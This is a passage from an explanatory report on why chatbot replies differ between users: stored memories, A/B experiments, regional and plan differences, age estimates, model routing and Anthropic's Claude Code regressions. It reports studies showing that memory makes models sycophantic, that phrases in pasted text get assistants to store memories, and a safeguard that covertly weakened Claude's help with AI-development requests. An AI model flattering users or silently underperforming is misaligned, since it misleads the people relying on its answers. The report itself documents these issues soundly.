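Jarin and colleagues also found that assistants can store memories from pasted text. They gave the assistants emails and notes that contained phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text, as a user might when drafting a reply. Copilot then stored 54 of the 83 attributes, up from 33, and Claude stored 39, up from 26. A user in that position might deny having told the chatbot to remember anything, because the instruction was in the pasted text.

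### Evidence that stored text changes answers

Wang and colleagues tested the effect with real accounts in their 800-user study. Nine of the thirteen prompts were requests for recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts. The participants, all in the United States, copied the replies into a survey, and the researchers compared them with the stateless API replies, which used no stored user data.

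The replies users received varied more than the stateless ones on all nine recommendation prompts and by all three of the study's measures, including the number of different suggestions in 100 replies. The drop in Tesla and Patagonia recommendations described earlier is part of this pattern. On one medical question from MMLU, users got all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the stateless runs.

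The study has other limits besides the differences between app and API mentioned earlier. Its models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and it predates the memory designs of 2026. The researchers also chose the four benchmark questions because the stateless models already gave varying answers to them, so the spread on those four does not estimate the spread on an average question.

The study's simulated users isolate the effect of user text better, because the researchers ran them through the API with no app around the model. They put either a stranger's earlier conversation or a short profile of an invented user before each question. Ten simulated users of each kind answered a 514-question subset of MMLU. Their scores differed by about 3.7 percentage points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. With GPT-4o mini, earlier conversations produced at least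 one answer not seen in ten runs without added text on 23% of the questions, and profiles did so on 13%. For Gemini the figures were 25% and 22%. Ten more runs without added text would also have produced some new answers by chance, so the added text doesn't account for all of these. On the recommendation prompts, the invented profiles tended to cause more variation than real accounts did. A tester who writes a fake profile to imitate Dana's account may therefore exaggerate the effect of memory.

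Several experiments test whether memory makes a chatbot too agreeable, which is directly relevant to Dana's case. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each. They gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. A judging model checked whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

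Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles, but Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it read the conversations themselves. An investigator therefore can't assume that an effect found in one model exists in another. The effect also doesn't always depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 15% and 9% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to any participant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a design that can separate personal effects from general ones. It compares the model's answers with no profile, with the right user's profile, and with the profile of somebody as different as possible. If a stranger's profile makes the model just as agreeable as Dana's own, the job offer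 in her memory doesn't explain the agreement.

Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher failure rates. They gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 memories, followed by questions that the memories shouldn't have affected. The median failure rate was 53% in cases testing whether an irrelevant memory would distort the answer, and 97% in cases testing whether the model would defer to the user's stored beliefs. These rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in daily use, because a search procedure had varied the memories and questions and kept the combinations that most reliably made models fail. They do show that a single misapplied memory can dominate an answer, even with models that were recent at the start of 2026.

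The layout of the memories matters as well. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on seven models, but grouped the memories by area of life instead of listing them all together. With the models and facts unchanged, their best layout reduced leakage into unrelated answers by 8.8% on average. A provider could make a change like this overnight, and it might change the chance of reproducing Dana's incident even though her memory page would look the same.

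A memory can affect a reply without being mentioned in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave models random selections of 15 facts from one user's profile and tested whether the output revealed which facts had been included. It found that output can reveal a memory without repeating it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that irrelevant personal memories also biased the details that AI agents filled in when they used tools. Searching Dana's reply for the words "job offer" can therefore confirm the memory's influence but can't rule it out.

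Users' impressions are weak evidence that a chatbot had stored information about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some got a model with summaries of their earlier sessions, some a model with a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and some a model with no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly through repeated contact, not through personalization. If Dana says the chatbot had "got to know her" before the incident, she may be right, but people can come to feel closer to a chatbot that has no memory.

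### Stale and misattributed memories

Most saved memories are reasonably faithful to what the user wrote. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of their entries were grounded in the user's own context, but this figure measures word overlap, not accuracy. On average, only 47% of an entry's words appeared in the message that triggered it. The share rose to 84% when the researchers also counted the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier memories, which suggests that old entries help shape new ones. A judging model rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At those rates, about two of Dana's 23 entries would have little or no basis in what she typed.

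Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the judging model couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred more than the conversation supported. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for a more interesting occupation for what was apparently a fictional character. ChatGPT stored the character's new job in sustainable fashion as a fact, and could easily treat the character as a real acquaintance of the user in a later conversation.

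An entry can also become outdated before the model reads it. OpenAI gives the example of a user at home in California who asks which takeaway restaurants are still open. Relying on a stale memory of a trip, ChatGPT suggests all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is just after five in the morning. In a screenshot, this reply would look like a strange malfunction, and nobody else could reproduce it. Venkatachary lists similar faults in Gemini, such as suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner or recommending the sequel to a book the user had returned.

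Facts that are true and current can also cause trouble. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer interviewed for the Hindustan Times article, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then linked his busy schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce, even after he objected.

In other cases the fact is about someone other than the user. Venkatachary describes a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother. Woodward describes a user who had hundreds of photographs from a golf course but was there only because of his son. When two people share an account, one may get career advice based on the other's résumé.

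The Hindustan Times article mentions a parent who asks about a child's symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and weeks later gets productivity advice for attention problems of her own. The example of an invented user, Lena, shows step by step how this could happen on ChatGPT.

1. On September 3, Lena writes, "My nine-year-old can't sit through homework. Could it be ADHD?" The service writes the entry "User is exploring ADHD symptoms and ways to stay focused." The child has dropped out of it.
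2. The service stores the entry separately. Lena deletes the chat a week later, but the entry stays.
3. On October 1, she asks, "How can I finish my afternoon reports faster?" The entry mentions staying focused, so the service selects it as relevant.
4. The model reads the entry next to her question. Nothing in front of it says that the ADHD question concerned a child.
5. It replies, "Since your ADHD makes long tasks difficult, work in ten-minute blocks." Lena posts a screenshot and asks how a chatbot could diagnose her.

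Strangers who paste her question get ordinary tips about planning and breaks. Even Lena may not get the strange reply again at once. Suppose the service selects the entry 60% of the time, the model then treats her as having ADHD in half of its replies, and without the entry it does so in 1%. On her account the rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.304$$

or about 30%, against 1% for everybody else. Five repeats on her own account would all miss it about 16% of the time. Each repeat in a normal chat also adds to her history, so a personalized temporary chat is the safer place to try.

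The entry could also have been accurate. If it had read "User's nine-year-old son may have ADHD", the model might still have answered Lena's question about reports with, "Try short blocks, as you might with your son's homework." The fault would then lie in selecting that fact or in how the model used it. Correcting the entry would fix the first version of the incident but not this one. To find out whether the remark went away, Lena would have to delete the entry and remove the information from any other source that still contained it.

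The same message might affect another assistant's memory differently. Claude doesn't store health information by default. Gemini is meant to avoid assumptions about health unless the user raises the subject, although Google acknowledges that it can confuse a relative's interests with the user's own. According to OpenAI's documentation, as cited by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT is trained not to store sensitive information unless asked, but they found health details in many of their participants' ChatGPT memories.

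## Experiment groups, regions, plans and account restrictions

Dana can read her custom instructions and delete her memories, but the row of her record that includes her cohort is marked only "Not visible to the user". The provider decides which experiments her account joins, which features to release to her plan and country, and whether to treat her as an adult. She can look up some of these decisions on a settings page and photograph them, but others are not shown to her.

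### How an experiment picks accounts

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two groups of users at the same time and compares the results. It wants to choose the groups at random, but it also wants each user to keep the same version from one visit to the next. A hash function makes both possible. It turns any text into a number that looks random, and it always turns the same text into the same number. The company can then calculate

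$$b = H(\text{salt}, \text{account ID}) \bmod 100$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the salt is text specific to one experiment. "Mod 100" means the remainder after dividing by 100, so $b$ is a whole number from 0 to 99. If the test covers 5% of accounts, those with $b$ from 0 to 4 get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Amplitude's *Experiment Evaluation*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, gives this rule for deciding who enters an experiment. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes a similar system with 10,000 numbers, which allows shares as small as 0.01%.

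With invented numbers, Dana and her friend Tomas might land as follows:

| Experiment | Dana | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Less cautious system prompt, 5% of accounts | 3, new version | 41, old version |
| Shorter replies, 5% of accounts | 77, old version | 2, new version |

The assignment persists because Statsig recalculates the number at each check, rather than looking it up in a stored list, and gets the same result. Dana's number in the prompt experiment would still be 3 if she reinstalled the app, switched to a laptop and came back a week later. Repeated tests on her account alone would therefore not separate the effect of that prompt from the effect of a saved memory.

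Several things can still move a user to another version. Changing the salt gives everybody a new number, and Amplitude advises companies to do this when a bug has spoiled an experiment. An experiment may also be open only to certain plans or countries, so Dana could drop out of it by upgrading or travelling. Statsig lets a company assign particular accounts to a group by hand, which overrides the hash.

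It is harder to predict which version people will get when they aren't logged in. The testing tool Unleash uses a session identifier when it has no user identifier, and a random number when it has neither, according to Unleash's *Stickiness*. Microsoft warns that identifiers stored in browser cookies are unstable, because a user who clears the cookies can be given the other version. A stranger who tests Dana's question in a series of private browser windows may therefore be switching versions without knowing it.

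Each experiment has its own salt so that the groups don't coincide. Without a salt, Amplitude explains, a user who got the new version in one experiment would get it in all of them. Separate salts also let a company run many tests on the same people. Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer wrote in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (2010) that Google evaluated almost every change that might affect users, including changes to the algorithms behind its results. O'Brien and Tang (2011), describing the same work, explain that Google arranged its experiments in layers so that a single web search could belong to several at once. This work predates chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to chatbot experiments.

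Suppose a chatbot company runs 20 independent experiments, each on 5% of accounts. The chance that Dana gets the new version in at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. She and Tomas match in any one experiment if both get the new version or both get the old one, which has a probability of $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. The chance that they match in all 20 is

$$0.905^{20} \approx 0.14$$

So two people on the same plan, in the same city and with the same visible settings would have all the same experiment assignments only about one time in seven. Many of the differences would affect only buttons or payment pages, not replies. Companies can also prevent particular experiments from overlapping. But neither Dana nor Tomas could tell which of their differences affected replies.

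### How a gradual release differs

A gradual release, or rollout, uses the same kind of number, but the company intends to give everyone the new version. It raises the share of users who have it in steps, so that it can stop if something breaks. In an experiment, the company keeps a comparison group on the old version until it has enough data to decide what to do.

VanHaren, writing for Statsig, explains that a 30% release goes to the first 30% of the numbers. At 5%, Dana, whose number is 3, gets the new version. Tomas, whose number is 41, gets it once the share passes 41%, and Dana keeps it. If the company then cuts the share to zero, both lose it. If it later restarts the same release at 5%, Dana gets it back and Tomas doesn't. Her strange replies could stop and return without any change to her settings, while his account stayed normal at 5% both times.

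Tracking the share of affected accounts over several days can help distinguish a gradual release from an experiment. If 5% of test accounts show the behaviour on Monday, 25% on Wednesday and all of them on Friday, a gradual release is a good explanation. A share that stays near 5% fits an experiment better, although it also fits a rare memory or a setting that few people use. Investigators should count tested accounts rather than screenshots posted online, because publicity increases the number of screenshots even when the behaviour isn't spreading.

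### Tests that companies have acknowledged

OpenAI says it runs an A/B test "with a small number of our users" once a candidate model has passed its other checks. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also went through this step. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. A person in such a test could post a reply from a model that most users never receive. If OpenAI then dropped the candidate, no outsider could test it again. Being asked to choose between two replies may be a sign of a test, so Dana should mention it if it happened to her.

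OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying Statsig, an experimentation platform it already used, and said the platform had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Statsig's documentation is therefore a reasonable guide to how ChatGPT experiments assign accounts, though it doesn't show which experiments are running or what share of accounts each one covers.

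Companies announce some tests publicly. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. After that, a screenshot of an advertisement from a free American account was plausible, and a Plus subscriber's failure to find one was no evidence against it. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is right, they changed what users in the test saw on the screen but not the answers they received.

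A company's description of a test can seem to conflict with what people see. Anthropic briefly removed its coding tool Claude Code from the Pro plan for new customers, then reversed the change after public objections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, described a small test on about 2% of new signups. Willison doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to saw the new price table and the Internet Archive had saved a copy. The public page may have changed for all visitors while the signup test covered few of them. Outsiders could not directly check the 2% figure.

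### Region, plan, app and workspace

Features often reach countries at different times. When OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A Pro user in Paris who read that week about a dot behaving oddly could not have tried to reproduce the behavior. OpenAI tested group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan for about a week before announcing a worldwide release, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT group chats roll out to everyone*.

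Legal requirements can cause such delays. OpenAI started estimating the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026 but scheduled the EU launch for some weeks later "to account for regional requirements". During that period, OpenAI could apply an extra safety check to an account in Ohio but not to one in Berlin with identical settings.

Where a model runs can matter separately from where the user is. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, does not support processing inside the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI says this limit depends on where the model runs, not on the user's location. If a company account has rules about where its data may go, an investigator should therefore record the processing region as well as the user's country.

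The voices available in ChatGPT vary by region and account. Language can also make a repeat test differ from the original. OpenAI warns that the quality of its audio transcripts may vary across languages, and a transcription error in an uploaded recording can change the words the model works from. A Spanish translation of Dana's typed message can't serve as an exact repeat because its wording is different.

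A subscription plan can decide which model answers. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab on October 7, 2026, users on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, starting a day later. If Dana's chatbot had been ChatGPT that month and the fifty strangers had used free accounts, none of them would have tested her version of GPT-6. Defaults can also differ between users on the same plan. In the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, OpenAI notes that some Plus and Pro users may see Terra at medium effort in the standard menu, while others see GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

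Differences between app versions are easy to overlook. ChatGPT's audio uploads, released on October 6, 2026, may depend on the app version, region, model and any workspace settings. A user whose older app can't accept a recording may paste a transcript instead, which gives the model a different input. An app that uses Statsig's software for phones and browsers may also keep an outdated experiment assignment while it stays open, because the software fetches assignments when it starts up.

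The phone apps have also begun to let people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts, each with its own memory, settings and subscription. Dana's record should therefore identify the account she was using as well as the phone.

On a work account, an administrator can make choices that the employee never sees. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, members could use Terra only if they had permission, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. OpenAI also explains that ChatGPT's improved memory, the continually revised summary, is off by default in healthcare workspaces and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data. An employee who asks the same question on a personal account may have a different model and a different kind of memory.

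### Age estimates and teen protections

ChatGPT estimates whether the holder of a personal account is under 18, even if they gave a date of birth at sign-up. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals: the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The estimate can change, so OpenAI can later move an account it has treated as an adult's to the teen version.

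The move changes the model's instructions and the content it may produce. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares the two versions, describes separate instructions for each. The adult instructions balance safety and helpfulness with the user's autonomy, and the teen instructions add protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek support in the real world. The teen version also reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Teens don't see advertisements, and safe search is on by default in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

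These differences could prevent testers from reproducing either a refusal or a reply that a user really received. Suppose a novelist posts that ChatGPT has suddenly refused to continue a violent scene it had been helping with for weeks. Other adults paste in the scene and ChatGPT continues it, so they accuse the novelist of inventing the refusal. ChatGPT may have refused because OpenAI's estimate of the novelist's age changed. Conversely, a tester whose account has teen protections may fail to get a graphic reply that another user received.

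When OpenAI moves an account from the adult version to the teen version, it emails the holder and prompts them in ChatGPT to verify their age. Users can see their current category under "Age" in the account settings. If the outside company Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections, which may take a short time, and stops estimating that account's age. An account also leaves the teen version when OpenAI identifies its holder as 18 or older, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says the holder will be notified beforehand. These notices concern the whole account and don't show whether teen protections caused a particular refusal in the novelist's chat, so the investigator should compare the date of the email with the date of the chat.

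A tester who opens a new account to check Dana's report might get stricter treatment than she did. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The Age setting would show whether this had happened, so Dana and the tester should both record it.

Two teen accounts can also differ. Linking a teen's account to a parent's adds safeguards. The parent may be able to turn off the safeguard that reduces sensitive content, but OpenAI says the other teen protections and limits stay in place. Parents can also control whether memory is on. Teens can't change the settings a parent manages, but they can ask ChatGPT which controls apply.

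### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. In this programming tool, Claude reads and edits files and runs commands over a long session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three separate changes, which also affected the company's office tool Cowork and a software kit for building agents.

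| Change | Active in 2026 | Models affected | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially anyone using these models |

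Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and it restored the higher default after more complaints.

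The reasoning bug came from an attempt to make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made an edit on later turns. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to save work on the next request. After a session had been idle for over an hour, the cache was gone and the service had to process the text again anyway. Anthropic therefore decided to drop the older reasoning once, at that point, and then go back to keeping the full history.

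Instead, the software dropped Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn of that session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude could lose even its reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The missing text also prevented the service from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

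Finally, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

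Users could have had different experiences during these weeks. Someone who worked in short sessions and had manually chosen high effort might have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who left a session open over a long lunch might have found Claude forgetful that afternoon but normal in a new session the next morning. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was active in an up-to-date copy. Together, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

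Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither employees' use of Claude Code nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and human and automated code review and several kinds of software test failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and inadvertently suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even employees testing the public build missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

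Some users had better evidence than a general impression. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and was reasoning less deeply. These findings fit Anthropic's explanation, although it doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. If the report was correct, the announced end date was wrong for at least some installations.

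None of the three changes altered the model itself or affected the API, so a tester who sent the same requests through the API would have got normal results and might have wrongly concluded that the users were mistaken. Opening a new session, usually a sensible way to start a test, would have removed the condition that triggered the reasoning bug. Much of this applies to chatbots, which also have system prompts, default amounts of reasoning and rules about how much of a conversation the model receives. If Dana returned to her conversation after a two-hour break, a faithful repeat should include the break. If a company says its staff can't reproduce an incident, the investigator should ask which build and experiment groups they were using.

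The comparison has limits. A programmer can often see that an edit has broken something, while people may disagree about whether career advice is bad. Claude Code has version numbers, so Anthropic could say that version 2.1.101 fixed the reasoning bug. A person using a chatbot on a website gets whatever the company is serving at that moment and seldom has thousands of session files to compare. The 3% drop came from a test of coding quality, so it doesn't show how much a similar instruction would change ordinary conversation.

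### What an outsider can find out

Even researchers with good controls can't see everything the provider assigns. Wang and colleagues audited chat interfaces using one network, one plan per provider and fresh browser profiles, and rotated their trials among several accounts. They still list experiment groups and unseen routing as possible influences on their results. They could rule out a large effect of timing, because the hour or day of a request explained at most 0.11% of the variation in correct answers after they accounted for the question and how they had accessed the model.

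The table sorts the states in this section by how an outsider can learn about them.

| State | Observe, infer or ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, app version, workspace membership | Observe | Settings pages |
| Age category in ChatGPT | Observe | Account settings; email about a change |
| Permissions set by an employer | Ask the administrator | Missing menu items are a clue |
| Region that the service has assigned | Infer | The user's location and the features on offer |
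| Progress of an announced release | Infer | Whether the feature has appeared, and on how many accounts |
| Experiment that changes the screen | Infer | Unfamiliar buttons, or a choice between two replies |
| Experiment that changes only the model or its instructions | Ask the provider | Repeated differences between matched accounts are a clue |
| Exact model version, and the server that ran it | Ask the provider | The model name on the screen is only a label |

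Dana should ask the provider whether, when she sent her message, her account was in any experiment or partial release that changed the model, the system prompt, the memory or the safety rules. A provider could easily answer a more general question, such as "Was anything unusual about this account?", without checking much. If its testing system works like Statsig's, it could answer the specific question even weeks later by looking up its record of which users received which version. It could also rerun the calculation with her account identifier and the old salt, if it still has the rules that were in force on November 10.

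## Automatic model choice and server assignment

Even if the provider tells Dana that her account was in no experiment on November 10, the fifty strangers could still have been testing a different system. Each time a message arrives, the service also picks a model, sets how much the model reasons before it answers, and sends the request to one of many servers. Dana's screen said "Auto", so software probably made the first two choices for her, and nobody outside the company could see the third.

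### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI made automatic model choice the default for logged-in ChatGPT users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 included a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller "mini" models took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on live data, including how often people switched models by hand and which replies they preferred. The same question could therefore start going to a different model even if OpenAI had not released a new one.

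OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the router was down for part of a day during the launch and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that OpenAI was also adjusting the boundary between the models and would make it clearer which one was answering. Someone who saved a poor answer that day and repeated the question two days later was testing a repaired router with a different boundary, under the same product name.

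The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI let users choose between those three modes later that month. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. After that, ChatGPT could switch to the reasoning model for a hard question on a paid account but stay on GPT-5.2 Instant for the same question on a free one.

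### What can trigger a switch

The usual reason for using a router is to send harder questions to more capable models, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the text. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) recorded which models six commercial routers chose for 800 test questions across 14 settings. The association between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, regardless of difficulty. In five settings, the routers tended to reserve expensive models for questions with short answers, which cost less to generate.

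Cost explains part of this. A router that has to save money gains most from the expensive model when it is likely to succeed and the cheap one is likely to fail. The paper gives the gain in accuracy as

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)$$

Here $d$ is the question's difficulty, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the abilities of the strong and the weak model, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of answering correctly. With abilities of 2 and 0, the strong model adds 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but only 4 at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail. A router built this way may send a moderately hard question to the strong model and a very hard one to the weak model. The study didn't cover the routers inside consumer chatbots, but it gives good reason not to assume that two equally difficult questions reach the same model.

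Sensitive content can override a user's own choice of model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, after strong reactions from users of the older GPT-4o, Nick Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that ChatGPT might switch individual messages to a reasoning model or GPT-5 mid-chat. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety" and that the switch became obvious only if they asked.

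On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and began sending conversations showing distress to it from Auto and from non-reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The same distressed message could therefore reach a slow reasoning model in September and a fast model in October. Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect the reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for detecting signs of risk that emerge over time, although a more careful reply doesn't necessarily come from a different model.

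Reaching a usage limit can move someone to a model that testers can't select. From March 2026, paying users who used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance got GPT-5.4 mini, which was not in the model menu. To reproduce one of its replies, a Plus subscriber would first have had to use up that allowance. Under the November 2026 rules, a $200 Pro plan subscriber who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Dana should therefore note how heavily she had used the chatbot that week and whether it displayed a message about limits.

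Which model answers can also depend on how much the provider trusts the account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's safety checks use "a range of account trust signals" but does not list them. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for security professionals and life-science organizations. A verified security company may get an answer from Opus 5 to a question that would send an ordinary account to the older Opus 4.8.

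Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders cannot check this directly. Load does affect which server handles a request and how many other requests that server processes at the same time. Both factors contributed to the faults Anthropic found in 2025.

### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in late 2026

By late November 2026, the same menu choice in ChatGPT could lead to several models. The table is based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Some paid plans don't include every thinking level.

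| Choice in the chat menu | Account | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Latest", from Instant to Extra High | Paid, once GPT-6.2 has reached the account | GPT-6.2 |
| "GPT-6", from Instant to Extra High | Paid, with the older menu | GPT-6 Sol |
| "GPT-6", Pro | Pro, Business or Enterprise | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra |
| "GPT-5.6 Sol", from Instant to Extra High | Paid | GPT-5.6 Sol |
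| Default chat, or "Think" | Free or Go | GPT-5.6 Luna |

If two Plus subscribers both picked "Latest" months ago and have not changed the setting since, one may now be using GPT-6.2 and the other GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's October release notes named GPT-6 Luna as the model for free accounts, but the help page contradicts this.

"Instant" can also mean different amounts of reasoning. On Business accounts, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the menu still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, and users can adjust this with the "Higher intelligence" setting. Plus and Pro users don't have that setting on the web and choose the thinking level themselves. On Enterprise and Edu accounts, Instant no longer moves to a higher level unless the workspace has specialized medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Older models in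 those workspaces may still switch for safety or for personal finance features.

According to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026), ChatGPT's dots select a model for each task and can use several for the same job. An incident involving a dot may therefore involve more than one model.

A model's settings can change while its name stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light levels, and unintentionally at the Extended level as well. It reduced Standard slightly again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day. A user who chose Extended throughout got less reasoning for more than three weeks under the same displayed name. Reopening an old chat can also change the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so a new reply in the original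 chat came from a different model than the one involved in the incident.

Claude users pick a model, but an automated safety check can change it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, explains that a flagged biology question may go to Opus 5 and a flagged cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8. Claude then shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The model menu stays on the substitute for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged question pauses the conversation instead.

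These checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected apps. Suppose a virologist asks Claude to shorten an email, and a stored memory about her laboratory work triggers the check. Opus answers her, but someone without that memory who pastes in the same email and request gets Fable. The memory has affected her reply even if Opus doesn't use it when editing the email.

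Which model answers a question can also depend on the date. Anthropic updated its biology check in August 2026, and switches from Fable 5 fell by about 85% in its tests. An everyday health question that went to Opus in July might have stayed with Fable in September.

Anthropic's disclosure was less complete when it launched Fable 5. For some requests about developing advanced language models, the company limited Claude's effectiveness without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after an outcry, the company promised to make these safeguards visible. Under the original policy, users could not have told from a correct model label that the safeguard had weakened the reply.

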